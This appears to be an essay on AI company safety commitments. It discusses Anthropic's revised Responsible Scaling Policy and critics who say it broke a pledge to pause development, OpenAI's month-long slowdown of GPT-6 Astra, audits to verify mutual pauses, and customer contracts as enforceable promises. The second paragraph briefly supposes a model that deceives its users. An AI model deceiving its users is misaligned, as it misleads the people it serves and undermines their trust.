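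Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider all developers' safety promises worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The critics have a strong case. The promise was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is one of the main reasons it would. This problem was also foreseeable, since O'Brien and colleagues discussed it in 2023.

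Anthropic's argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. If several companies are about to build models with the same dangerous ability, a pause by one company may only change who builds one first. But withdrawing a model that deceives its users protects them unless they switch to one that is just as deceptive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports and external reviews of them. Anthropic (2026) says the new version is meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may learn more from these reports than from the old promise, but they can't make Anthropic act on them. The company can also keep changing the policy, and it lists three further versions by the end of May.

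OpenAI did keep a similar promise in August, when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to. That delay lasted about a month and affected a model nobody was using yet. Anthropic's six-week delay in November came after it had given up its promise. Neither case shows that a company would keep such a promise if doing so required a long pause or the withdrawal of a popular product.

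A promise to pause if competitors do the same would address Anthropic's main objection, but each company would need proof that the others had paused. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 audits partly for this purpose, and think governments might use them to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Until such audits are possible, a developer could put its promise into contracts with customers, who could sue if it broke the promise. The developer would find these contracts much harder to change than a policy on its own website.
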